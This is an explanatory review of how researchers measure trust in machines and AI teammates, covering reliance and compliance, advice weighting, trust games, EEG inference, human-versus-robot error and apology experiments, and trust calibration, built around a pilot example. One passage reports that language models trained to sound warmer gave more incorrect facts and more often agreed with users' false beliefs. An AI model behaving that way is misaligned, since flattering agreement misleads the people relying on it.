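In research on alarms, "reliance" has the narrower meaning of not checking for a problem while the machine is silent, and "compliance" means acting when it gives an alert. Suppose the pilot's aircraft sends an alert when it finds a vehicle and otherwise stays silent. Of 20 valleys, four contain vehicles. The aircraft finds all four but also gives four false alarms, so it is right in 16 valleys, or 80%. It is always right when it stays silent but only half the time when it sends an alert. A pilot who knows this might turn away after four of the eight alerts and never check a valley where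 the aircraft stayed silent. Her compliance would be 50% and her reliance 100%.

A single overall trust score would hide this pattern. The pattern is easy to explain if she estimates the reliability of alerts and of silence separately, but harder to explain as a bond, because the alerts and the silence come from the same teammate.

When a machine gives advice, researchers often report the agreement rate, which is how often a person's final answer matches the machine's. This can exaggerate the machine's influence, since people may have reached the same answer alone. The switching rate avoids this problem by measuring how often people adopt the machine's answer after first disagreeing with it. If a pilot and her aircraft initially agree on 14 of 20 images, and she switches to the aircraft's answer on three of the other six, the agreement rate is 85% (17 of 20), but the switching rate is 50%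 (3 of 6).

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far the person moves towards the advice. Suppose the pilot first estimates that a convoy is 100 km away, the aircraft advises 140 km, and she settles on 130 km:

weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = 30/40 = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The formula works poorly when the advice is close to her first estimate, which was 100 km. If the aircraft had advised 102 km and she had settled on 105 km, the weight would be 5/2, or 2.5. If it had advised 100 km, the formula would divide by zero, even though the agreement might have made her much more confident.

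The weight also depends on what she thinks of her own judgement. Suppose her errors and the aircraft's are independent, and neither she nor the aircraft tends to guess too high or too low. If V is the variance of her errors and A is the variance of the aircraft's, she minimises her expected squared error by giving the advice a weight of V/(V + A). A weight of 0.75 is right if her variance is three times the aircraft's. If she got tired and her variance doubled, the right weight would rise to 6/7, or about 0.86, even though she thought no better of the aircraft. Researchers who want to measure trust in the machine alone therefore have to measure self-confidence as well.

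Other measures record how people supervise a machine, such as how often they check its work, how long they take to respond to its prompts, or how often they override it. An operator who seldom checks a machine may trust it, but she may also be too busy to look. Close attention is ambiguous too, since McAllister found that colleagues watch each other out of concern as well as doubt. Researchers could distinguish the two by observing what the operator does after noticing a problem. Taking the task back suggests doubt, while slowing down so that the machine can finish looks more like help.

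None of these measures alone shows whether people followed the machine when they should have, because that also depends on how often the machine was right.

### Money, help and cooperation

Researchers can measure a bond only in situations where the other party could gain by letting the person down. Economists create such situations with trust games. A player might receive $10 and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. If the player sends $6, the partner receives $18. If the partner then returns $9, the player ends up with $13.

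Sending money makes the player vulnerable to the partner's choice, which fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. But a player who cares only about money should send it too if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. The amount she sends could reflect her estimate of the partner's behaviour, her taste for gambling, or a wish to be generous. Researchers can separate some of these explanations by also offering her a lottery with the same odds and payments. If she chooses differently with the partner than with the lottery, the odds alone cannot explain her choice.

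Another problem is that a computer partner has no use for money, so it gives nothing up when it returns some. The human player may also think she is really playing against the people who programmed it, in which case the game measures her trust in them.

A strain test can use help instead of money. For example, a researcher could count how many minutes a pilot takes away from her own task to free a stuck aircraft. This tests the pilot's goodwill towards the aircraft, not her expectation that it will help her. To test that expectation, the researcher could offer her a task that she can finish only if the aircraft interrupts its own work. If she accepted, she would be depending on the aircraft for help that conflicts with its assigned goal.

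The National Academies' committee argues for measuring trust in teams by cooperation. It accepts that reliance and compliance may be adequate measures when a machine has a narrow, well-defined role. But when team members' goals differ, trust also affects whether they give something up for the team, which a record of accepted and rejected advice would not show. The committee also wants behavioural measures that do not interfere with the work, and researchers can observe cooperation without asking anyone to stop and fill in a form.

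However, a pilot may cooperate with an aircraft out of calculation rather than a bond, helping it only because she expects help in return. A researcher could rule out this motive by telling her that the mission will end before the aircraft can return the help. If she still helps, she may be doing it for the squadron rather than the aircraft, which would show commitment to the team's goal but not trust in the machine.

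How members talk to each other might also reveal a bond. Researchers could look for people who admit mistakes or ask for help, based on De Visser and colleagues' emphasis on vulnerability, or count friendly and hostile remarks, following Gottman's method. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* analysed the language of crews who worked with armed robotic vehicles. The crews that performed better communicated more formally and used more words about perception, such as words for seeing and hearing. Formal talk may be a sign of good procedure, but it would be unexpected in a close bond. The finding also links language to performance more directly than to trust.

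Researchers are still looking for reliable signs of team trust in questionnaires, behaviour and physiological recordings. Crowell, Chhan and colleagues searched for possible indicators in all three, using data from soldiers in a simulated combat vehicle. The data came from a study of crew size and technology aids, so the missions were not designed to raise or lower trust.

### Trust from brain activity

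A machine that could measure trust from bodily signals would not need to interrupt its user. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30% without warning. The students could move a slider between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust) at any time, while 62 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

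Bales and colleagues then built separate models for each student to predict the slider's position. Some models used the strength of the signal in different brain regions. Others used how closely the signals from different regions were synchronised, which Bales and colleagues expected to predict trust better. For the most successful combination of regions, at the front and centre of the head, synchronisation predicted trust better than signal strength in all ten students.

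The typical error fell by at most 8% for four students, but by up to 67% for another, or 0.523 on the scale from 0 to 1. These two figures imply that this student's original error was about 0.78. Predicting 0.5 every time would have done better, because it can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Much of the improvement therefore came from an exceptionally poor starting point. For the student with the next largest improvement, the same arithmetic gives a fall from about 0.20 to 0.13.

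The models may also have picked up something other than trust. The students saw the robot's mistakes as they happened, so the signals could reflect surprise or closer attention. The signals could also reflect the students moving a mouse to report their trust, because Bales and colleagues associate the front and centre of the head partly with control of movement. The models were trained and tested on moments from the same session, so fatigue, or anything else that changed along with the slider over the hour, could have improved their predictions.

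The instructions quoted Lee and See's definition of trust but added that trust could include feelings towards the robot. The students could therefore report confidence, affection or a mixture of the two. Because the models learned to predict these slider ratings, even perfect predictions would not show whether trust is a social bond or an estimate of reliability. The models must also be trained on each person's own ratings, so they cannot yet replace the slider.

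Other bodily signals have similar problems. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) left physiological measures out of their analysis of trust. The ones they considered practical for pilots track arousal, which they think has more to do with stress than with trust.

### When answers and behaviour disagree

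Ranes and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. Seventeen US Army aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of the tasks. They completed four trials of about five minutes each and filled in Jian's questionnaire after each trial. The researchers used "delegation" for switching the automation on unprompted, "compliance" for switching it on after a prompt, and "reliance" for how long it stayed on.

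The aviators' trust scores predicted none of these. Their task and workload mattered more. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high; their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not. Someone who measured trust by compliance would have concluded that the busiest aviators trusted the automation most.

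With only 17 aviators, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The aviators also used the automation about as often when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, and may not have noticed the difference in such short trials. They gave one set of trust ratings per trial but decided separately for each task whether to use the automation, so the ratings would not show if an aviator trusted it to track a target but not to handle the radio.

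People's reported trust sometimes matches their behaviour. Hartzler asked participants to report their trust while they worked, and they more often behaved in ways that indicated high trust when they reported high trust. Asking at the moment of the decision may partly explain why these results differed from the aviators', though the experiments also differed in other ways.

Even accurate trust ratings may not change at the same time as behaviour. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) points out that a change in trust may not coincide with a decision to rely because of the state of the task. For example, a pilot might lose trust in her aircraft halfway through a valley but have no chance to act on this until the next valley. A researcher who compared each rating with her behaviour in the same minute would find no connection.

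These problems remain even when a questionnaire predicts people's intentions. In McGrath and colleagues' first two experiments, models that included scores on Jian's questionnaire explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an AI system. But people rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, after reading about a system they had never used. They had no other tasks and lost nothing if the system failed. Scores on the same questionnaire did not predict what the aviators did a few minutes at a time under pressure.

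Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, mention that people answering questionnaires may give the answer they think is socially acceptable and may misremember what they felt. Asking more often reduces reliance on memory but interrupts the work. Ficke and colleagues therefore favour combining questionnaires with other measures.

A more basic problem is that a questionnaire can introduce the idea it is meant to detect. Someone who has thought of a navigation system only as accurate or inaccurate may still rate its integrity when asked, perhaps by treating "integrity" as another word for consistency. If ratings of integrity and reliability then rise together, the researcher cannot tell whether people see two qualities in the machine or have given one opinion twice. The National Academies' committee has a related worry that statistical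 analyses based on what lay people mean by "trust" may describe everyday use of the word but leave out a work partner's purpose, process and performance.

McGrath and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people simply carry their trust in other people over to machines. Scores on Jian's questionnaire rose fairly consistently with participants' general tendency to trust machines, but usually not with their tendency to trust other people. This is easier to explain if most participants were judging a machine than if they were responding to a new colleague. However, a brief story about a phone plan gives people little chance to form a bond, so the result is better evidence about first impressions than about long partnerships.

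Researchers could reduce the risk of suggesting an answer by asking people to describe the machine in their own words before giving them a list of qualities to rate. They could also combine measures that have different weaknesses. If a pilot calls her aircraft loyal, gives up time to help it when it cannot help her in return, and forgives its mistakes more readily than those of an equally accurate stranger, workload or the wording of a questionnaire is unlikely to explain all three.

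| Measure | Account it suits | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's questionnaire | Mixed, mainly reliability | Overall confidence and suspicion | Whether a low score means doubt about ability or about honesty |
| Questionnaires adapted from McAllister | Both, with separate scores | Belief in competence, and felt closeness | Whether statements about mutual care make sense for a machine |
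| Multidimensional measure | Both, with separate scores | Performance trust and moral trust | Goodwill, in the first version, and how many people reject the moral words unless researchers report it |
| Reliance and compliance | Reliability | Responses to silence and to alerts | Effects of workload or lack of choice |
| Agreement and switching | Reliability | How often a person ends up with the machine's answer | Why the person accepted it |
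| Weight given to advice | Reliability | How far advice moves an estimate | Whether trust in the machine or self-confidence changed |
| Monitoring | Mainly reliability | How closely a person checks the machine | Whether the person is doubtful, concerned or just busy |
| Money sent in trust games | Either | Willingness to depend on another's choice | Whether the player expects goodwill or calculates a return |
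| Costly help and cooperation | Bond | Willingness to give something up | Whether it is for the machine, the team or a future favour |
| Team communication | Mainly bond | How members treat each other | Whether a way of talking reflects trust or procedure |
| EEG | Neither by itself | Brain activity that accompanies reported trust | Whether the activity reflects trust, attention, surprise or movement |

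## Experiments that tell the two accounts apart

To tell a bond from an estimate, researchers have to keep a partner's performance the same and change something else, such as who the partner is, what it seems to intend, or what it says after a mistake. Suppose the pilot flies 20 missions with a human wingman and 20 with an uncrewed aircraft, and each finds the vehicles in 18 valleys and misses them in two. On the reliability account, she should trust both equally. On the bond account, she may forgive the wingman sooner, and she should mind a miss less if he was trying to help her than if he was looking after himself. An apology that tells her nothing new, like the aircraft's message of regret, should help only on the bond account.

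The reliability account predicts that a person will trust two equally accurate partners the same amount only if she expected the same of both at the start. If she expected more of one, her estimates would differ at first and converge as the partners' records grew. An early difference in trust is therefore weak evidence of a bond, and a lasting difference is stronger.

### Why a machine's first error can be costly

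Many researchers think people start out expecting automation to be nearly perfect, an assumption psychologists call the perfect automation schema, but expecting other people to make mistakes. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues explain in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* that this may make people less forgiving of a machine, because its error contradicts what they expected.

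The simple Beta model does not explain this well. In that model, if someone expects 98% success and is as confident as if they had seen 50 trials, one error lowers their estimate only to about 96%.

A first error lowers trust much more if people think a machine either works or is broken. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 95% chance that her aircraft is sound and a 5% chance that it has a fault. A sound aircraft would miss a vehicle once in a thousand searches, and a faulty one would miss 30% of the time, so she expects hers to succeed in about 98% of searches. Because a sound aircraft would hardly ever miss, after one miss she should think it about 94% likely that hers is faulty, and her estimate of its success rate should fall to about 72%. If she expects her wingman to succeed 90% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten trials, one miss lowers her estimate of him only to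 82%.

In this example, she trusts the aircraft more than the wingman before the miss and less afterwards, even though each has made one mistake. She has reasoned correctly throughout, so a steep fall in trust after a machine's first error is not evidence against the reliability account.

People probably differ in how much they expect of machines. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) say in their review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, that some people are especially inclined to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than humans. They also describe a rival idea, usually called "computers are social actors", that people treat computers by the same social rules they use with each other, mostly without noticing. If that is right, the pilot should react to both misses in much the same way.

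### Human-like advisers that get worse

The best-known experiments on these questions gave people advice that slowly got worse. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) compared advice from a computer, an avatar and a human. According to Alarcon and colleagues, participants guessed the next number in a pattern of digits, and the adviser then suggested an answer.

Trust fell as the advice got worse, but it fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. This effect was stronger when there was more uncertainty. It largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, because all of them then kept people's trust about equally well.

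These results contradict the simplest form of the reliability account, because advisers with the same record did not receive the same trust. But they fit a version in which people start with different expectations of different advisers. Participants who expected a human-like adviser to make some mistakes would learn less from each mistake. Uncertainty would strengthen this effect if it made wrong advice harder to recognise, because people would then have less evidence against their first impression.

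*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) replicated the experiment with a vocabulary task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was right 100% of the time at first, then 67.5%, 50% and 0%. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Every participant worked with all four, so people could easily notice that the advisers were getting worse in the same way. An adviser that is always wrong may also lose people's trust whatever it looks like.

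In 2017, de Visser and colleagues tried to influence the bond more directly by giving some of their 84 male participants oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust between people, and the others a placebo. The men then worked with a computer, an avatar or a human adviser. Oxytocin made them trust the avatar more and follow its advice more often, but made little difference with the computer or the human. *Our Robots, Our Team* cites work on oxytocin and automated agents, and suggests that the hormone might help explain why people treat robots on their own team almost as well as human teammates.

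A hormone gives people no information about the quality of advice, so the reliability account can explain its effect only as a bias in their estimates. The effect is better evidence of a social influence on trust than the resilience results are. However, it appeared with an avatar but not with a human, which would be strange for a social bond, and the experiment did not include women.

Social cues can also affect trust without creating goodwill. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simplified air-traffic control game with artificial teammates that held different military ranks. Participants were more willing to accept recommendations from human-like teammates of low rank, and blamed them less when a shared task failed. A low rank doesn't indicate that a teammate cares about anyone. Perhaps people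 expect less of a subordinate, or feel safer with one because they can overrule it.

Bailey (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, found that human-like features could increase trust in an AI teammate, but their effect depended on how reliable the AI was. She also tested AI that adapted its social behaviour to what people expected. Adapting well could increase trust, but adapting badly reduced it by more.

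### Clumsy, selfish and dishonest partners

The accounts also differ on whether the reason for a bad result matters. Alarcon and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a version of the trust game. Each of their 44 participants acted as a banker with $50, and in each of five rounds lent a partner between $1 and $13. The partner, called the runner, then had two minutes to collect valuable boxes in a virtual maze before deciding how much money to return. Some participants played with a person in another room, and others with a small humanoid robot on their desk. In both cases the runner's moves were prerecorded.

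In the third and fourth rounds, the runner let the banker down in one of three ways. A clumsy runner bumped into buildings and searched areas without boxes. A selfish one collected mostly red boxes, whose value it did not have to share. A dishonest one played well but returned less than it had promised. The banker got the same amount back in each case, so only the apparent reason for the loss differed.

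Whether the runner was incompetent or was cheating them made no detectable difference to how much people lent. Alarcon and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.01 for the effect of the type of failure on loans, which means it explained roughly 1% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. People lent less as the game went on in both cases, apparently because they were losing money. The reliability account predicts this if they were estimating their returns.

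Clumsiness lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than selfishness or dishonesty did, as one would expect. But ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by similar amounts whatever the runner had done. Participants may have assumed that a runner who lost their money by bumping into walls did not care much about them, or they may have based all three ratings on one overall opinion of the runner.

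The type of partner had no clear effect on the ratings, and people did not expect more of the robot before the first failure. But they went on to lend the robot more than the human, an effect of 0.12, which is the opposite of what the near-perfection expectation predicts. Alarcon and colleagues also found weak evidence, just short of statistical significance, that broken promises lowered the human's integrity ratings more than the robot's, while clumsiness lowered the robot's more. They suggest that participants may not have thought a robot capable of betraying them, which is close to what Ryan and other philosophers argue.

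The experiment is too small to show that people treat humans and robots alike. It had six combinations of partner and failure, with about seven people in each. Even comparing 22 people with 22 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Alarcon and colleagues also say their sample was too small. The robot moved and talked beside the participants, whereas they met the human partner only briefly at the start. Some participants may also have found a greedy robot confusing, since a robot has no use for money.

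### One missing block

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) compared a human and a robot that made the same mistake and apologised in the same words. Forty people built figures from toy blocks, following spoken instructions from a teammate seated behind them. Twenty had a human teammate, and the other 20 had Navel, a humanoid robot that used the language model GPT-5 mini to answer questions.

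The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left a block out of its instructions, then admitted that the mistake was its own. Before the third round, it apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to be more careful. Its instructions in that round were correct. After each round, participants rated the teammate's competence and benevolence, and their own willingness to depend on it.

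| Average rating | Teammate | After the first round | After the mistake | After the third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to depend | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

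The competence ratings are almost exactly what the reliability account predicts. The human and the robot started at nearly the same level, fell by about two points and 1.8 points respectively, and then mostly recovered. Guo had expected the robot's rating to fall further after a mistake, in line with the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. But a steeper fall would have required participants to think the robot more competent than the human at first, and they did not.

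Ratings of benevolence followed a different pattern. At first, participants thought the human cared about them much more than the robot did, but the robot's rating rose by more than a point after its mistake. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the robot had taken responsibility, and one wrote approvingly that it had been willing to take the blame. Admitting the mistake may have been the first thing the robot did that looked like concern for its partner.

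When Guo averaged the three ratings, trust in the human fell by 1.31 points and trust in the robot by only 0.33. She suggests that people were more disappointed in the human because they had expected more. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they had expected about the same competence from both. The robot's average fell less because its benevolence rating rose, which partly offset a large fall in its competence rating.

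Willingness to depend is the hardest result for the reliability account to explain. After the third round, participants thought the two teammates about equally competent but were still less willing to depend on the robot. Guo's statistical model estimates the gap at 0.75 points, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.16 and 1.35. A difference in perceived benevolence could explain the gap, but by then that difference had become too small to establish with so few participants.

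The robot was also more tiresome to work with, which could explain the result without goodwill. Several participants complained that it was slow and that they had to repeat themselves before it understood them. Although the two teammates made the same number of mistakes, people may prefer not to depend on a tiresome teammate, however accurate it is. Guo also recruited participants through friends and family, used friends or her sister as the human teammate, and considered people's availability when assigning them to groups, so some differences between the groups may not be due to chance.

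Participants' comments suggest that they held the human teammate responsible for forgetting the block but wanted to find the cause of the robot's mistake. Some scolded or teased the human, usually in a friendly way. Participants who worked with the robot more often asked it how the mistake had happened, and one doubted that it really understood what had gone wrong. However, Guo selected these few remarks as illustrations, and most participants wrote no comments.

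*Broken Trust* reran a study in which a robot failed repeatedly, but replaced the robot with a human actor. Trust fell significantly after the human's failures too.

### Whether an apology repairs trust

Guo's experiment cannot show that the apology worked, because everyone heard it and then saw the teammate do well. The simple Beta model predicts a recovery without any apology. If someone starts with no idea how good a teammate is, their estimate will be 0.67 after one success, 0.50 after a failure and 0.60 after another success. The competence ratings fell and then rose in the same way.

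The message also combined an explanation, a promise and an apology. An explanation can be evidence of how the teammate works, so it may justify a higher estimate even on the reliability account. A promise could also be evidence, if the teammate usually keeps its promises. An apology on its own contains no information about the next round, so it should raise trust only on the bond account. To find out which part matters, a researcher would have to give each part to a different group and measure trust before the next round begins.

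In Alarcon and colleagues' game, ratings of benevolence and integrity partly recovered after the runner made amends in the last round. Participants made their last loan before they saw the runner make amends, so the experiment does not show whether they would also have risked more money.

*Almost Human* is better evidence for an effect of repair, because de Visser and colleagues compared advisers with and without it. Human-like repair brought the computer up to the level of the human adviser, which suggests that what a partner says after an error can matter more than what it looks like. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* takes a similar view, as its title indicates. But the repair result comes from the same set of experiments as the resilience effect that Hapsari and colleagues could not reproduce, and it would be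 more convincing if someone reproduced it with systems people use today.

### Friendly talk and equal advice

Some experiments have tested friendliness when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Trust Project* (Rivers, Lohani and colleagues, US Air Force, 2016), 66 people worked with a simulated robot. The robot first talked with half of them about feelings and teamwork, and only exchanged information with the other half. Each participant then imagined being stranded on the moon and ranked ten items by how useful they would be for getting home. The robot's ranking always differed from the participant's by the same amount, so neither group had more reason to think its advice was good.

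Among people who had the friendly conversation, those who trusted the robot more also changed their rankings more to match the robot's, with a standardised slope of 0.60. In the other group, the slope was practically zero. This suggests that trust may affect what people do only once there is some relationship, but the difference between the slopes was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the analysis covered only about 40 of the participants. People also rated their trust after the task, so some may have inferred that they trusted the robot from having followed it.

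*The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* reports that people had more trust in an agent that said it had helped them than in one that gave no help. Participants did not see the agents as separate individuals, even when the agents had different colours. If people feel gratitude towards an agent but do not distinguish it from another, the gratitude should pass to the other agent as easily as an estimate of reliability would. The bond account predicted instead that the pilot's trust would not pass so easily to a second aircraft from the squadron.

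The partner's identity made little difference to trust in a more recent experiment with a language model. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, had 126 people plan an astronomy column and write an article for it, either with an AI partner based on the model DeepSeek or with someone they took for another participant. Both kinds of partner sometimes left out information or were vague. Trust in the AI and the human differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

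Chen and Zhang also report that vague messages damaged trust slightly more when they came from the AI. This result is hard to interpret because each participant apparently experienced both kinds of misunderstanding but rated their trust only once, at the end, so the effects of the two kinds cannot be separated. Elsewhere the article describes four separate groups, which does not fit that design.

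### Averages across many experiments

With samples this small, it makes sense to combine results. Peter Hancock and colleagues did so for trust in robots in 2011. The factors in their meta-analysis had an average correlation of 0.26 with trust, and an average effect of 0.71 standard deviations in experiments. The robot's characteristics, including its performance, contributed most to trust, and the environment contributed moderately. Alarcon and colleagues report that a 2020 update again found performance, such as a robot's failure rate and reliability, to be the strongest predictor of trust. Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues later combined 65 articles on trust in AI and concluded that some factors that influence trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs.

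These results favour the reliability account, but a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in trust. A factor's average effect also depends on how much researchers chose to vary it. An experiment comparing a robot that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 55% of the time will show a large effect of reliability. If it also compares a plain robot with one that has a painted smile, it will probably show a small effect of appearance. Pooling many such experiments would make reliability look more important than social ties, even if none of them had tested a strong social tie.

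Most experiments are also short. A meta-analysis of first encounters can show what people think of a machine that is new to them, but it gives little evidence about a crew that has worked with one for a year. The questionnaires add to the problem because many of their statements are about dependability.

### When people ignore the record

In some situations people seem to follow a machine whatever they know about its performance. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and in half the cases it guided them badly. A few minutes later, when artificial smoke filled the corridor and a fire alarm went off, all 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

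On a simple reading of the reliability account, the people who had seen the robot fail should have been less willing to follow it. A social bond does not explain their behavior any better, since they had known the robot for only a few minutes. They may have relied on its apparent purpose, reasoning that a building would not have an emergency robot that could not find the exit. Or they may have relied on it without trusting it, like the pilot who uses a doubtful report because a missile warning has sounded. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment could not show whether its earlier mistakes had weakened their trust without changing what they did.

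Friendlier models can also perform worse. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They gave more incorrect facts and poor medical advice, and supported more conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

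Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy, not trust, so their results do not show which account is correct, but they do show why it matters. If people can check a model's answers and trust it only as far as its record justifies, they should trust the warm version less, because it is less accurate. If they respond to its warmth, they may trust it more even though it misleads them more often. Later models may be warm without being less accurate, since developers can train for both together.

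### An estimate with two parts

The reliability account predicted the results well wherever people judged competence. In the Delft experiment, judgments of the human's and the robot's competence rose and fell almost in parallel, and in the trust game the size of people's loans did not depend on why the runner had returned too little. In neither experiment did people punish machines more than humans for a first error, as had been predicted. That prediction comes from research on automated aids, and people who have used chatbots may no longer assume that a machine that talks is nearly perfect.

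Whether the partner was a human or a robot also mattered, but people did not always favor the same one. They were more willing to depend on the human when building figures from blocks, but more willing to lend to the robot after it had cost them money. Neither a general preference for human partners nor a general faith in machines can explain both results.

Both results make sense if people judge separately whether a partner *can* do what they need and whether it *will*. Many people probably think a robot wants nothing for itself. This was reassuring in the trust game, because such a partner has no reason to keep the money. In the building task there was nothing to steal, and the same belief may have counted against the robot, because a partner that wants nothing doesn't want to help either.

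The pilot could reason in the same way. Suppose her wingman finds vehicles in 90% of valleys when he tries, but has a 20% chance of skipping a search that puts him in danger. His success rate in a dangerous valley is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so an aircraft that finds vehicles in 85% of valleys and never skips a search is the better choice there. If she is shot down and needs someone to abandon the plan and look for her, she may think the wingman 95% likely to come and the aircraft, which has no instructions for this, only 30% likely. She would then prefer the wingman, even if the aircraft were better at searching.

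This mixed account includes goodwill among the things people estimate. It leaves out the part of a bond that is not an estimate, such as forgiving a friend who will probably let you down again. The evidence for that part is mainly the oxytocin experiment (2017), the effect of human-like repair in *Almost Human* (2016), and perhaps the remaining reluctance to depend on the Delft robot. Since the first two studies, people have become used to machines that converse.

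Experiments like these may also be too short to reveal such a bond. Guo's participants spent three rounds of about six minutes with their teammate, and the runner in the trust game had two minutes per round. The bond account depends on shared history, so a fairer test would give people an identical replacement for a machine they have worked with for months, as the squadron did with the pilot.

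## When trust matches what the machine can do

A pilot who has flown with the same aircraft for months may trust it a lot, because of its record or because she has grown attached to it. Her trust helps the squadron only if it is high where the aircraft does well and low where it does badly. Researchers call this appropriate trust, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, which covers work from 2012 to June 2022, found no agreed definition. The review groups definitions by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions, and notes that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance.

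### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below it.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the pilot flies with three aircraft that are right in 60%, 80% and 95% of valleys, and she expects them to be right in 75%, 78% and 82%. Her average trust is exactly right, but her resolution is poor because her trust varies by only seven points while the aircraft's capability varies by 35.

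Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity may trust an aircraft's camera but not its radio relay. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it falls when haze comes down and rises when the haze clears, whereas trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes.

Trust can therefore be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in every case. Suppose 80% of valleys are open and 20% are wooded, and the aircraft is right in 90% of the open ones and 60% of the wooded ones. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. A pilot who always trusts the aircraft at 84% has no resolution, and trusts it six points too little over open valleys and 24 points too much over wooded ones. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) sets a stricter standard, under which trust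 corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and performance, and the user neither misuses nor neglects the system.

Statisticians describe the same problem in terms of groups. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction as calibrated for a set of groups if the stated confidence equals the true average within each group. The pilot's 84% is calibrated if all valleys form one group. If open and wooded valleys are separate groups, she needs to say 90% for open valleys and 60% for wooded ones. As the groups shrink towards single valleys, a calibrated prediction approaches the best anyone could make with the available information.

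### What finer calibration is worth

Suppose the pilot is right 80% of the time when she searches a valley herself, whether it is open or wooded. If she knows only that the aircraft is right in 84% of valleys, she would always send it, and the team would be right in 84%. If she knows how it does on each kind of ground, she can send it into the open valleys and search the wooded ones herself. The team is then right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 88%, although neither she nor the aircraft has become better at searching.

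Now suppose that she too is right in 90% of open valleys and 60% of wooded ones. The team is then right in 84% of valleys however she divides the work by terrain, so knowing the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses doesn't help her. In a passage that the National Academies quote, Chiou and Lee make the general point that calibrating trust does not matter when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated. They use this to help explain why better calibration in experiments has not always improved results.

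Two searchers can be equally accurate, however, without making the same mistakes. If the pilot's errors and the aircraft's are independent and both search every valley, at least one of them is right in 96% of valleys. A pilot who could always tell which report to believe would be right that often, even though knowing the terrain does not help her. If the two always make the same mistakes, the team can reach at most 84%. How much the team can gain from calibration therefore depends on how often its members disagree and whether anyone can tell who is right.

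### Right and wrong switches

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how well people can tell. A person answers a question, receives the AI's advice and then answers again. Like the switching rate, their measure leaves out the cases in which the first answer and the advice are the same. It gives two rates for the rest:

relative AI reliance = right switches to the machine's answer / cases where only the machine was right

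relative self-reliance = right decisions to keep one's own answer / cases where only the person was right

Suppose the pilot and the aircraft both search 100 valleys, with the same accuracy as in the 88% example.

| Who is right at first | Open valleys | Wooded valleys | All valleys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| Only the aircraft | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Only the pilot | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 4 |

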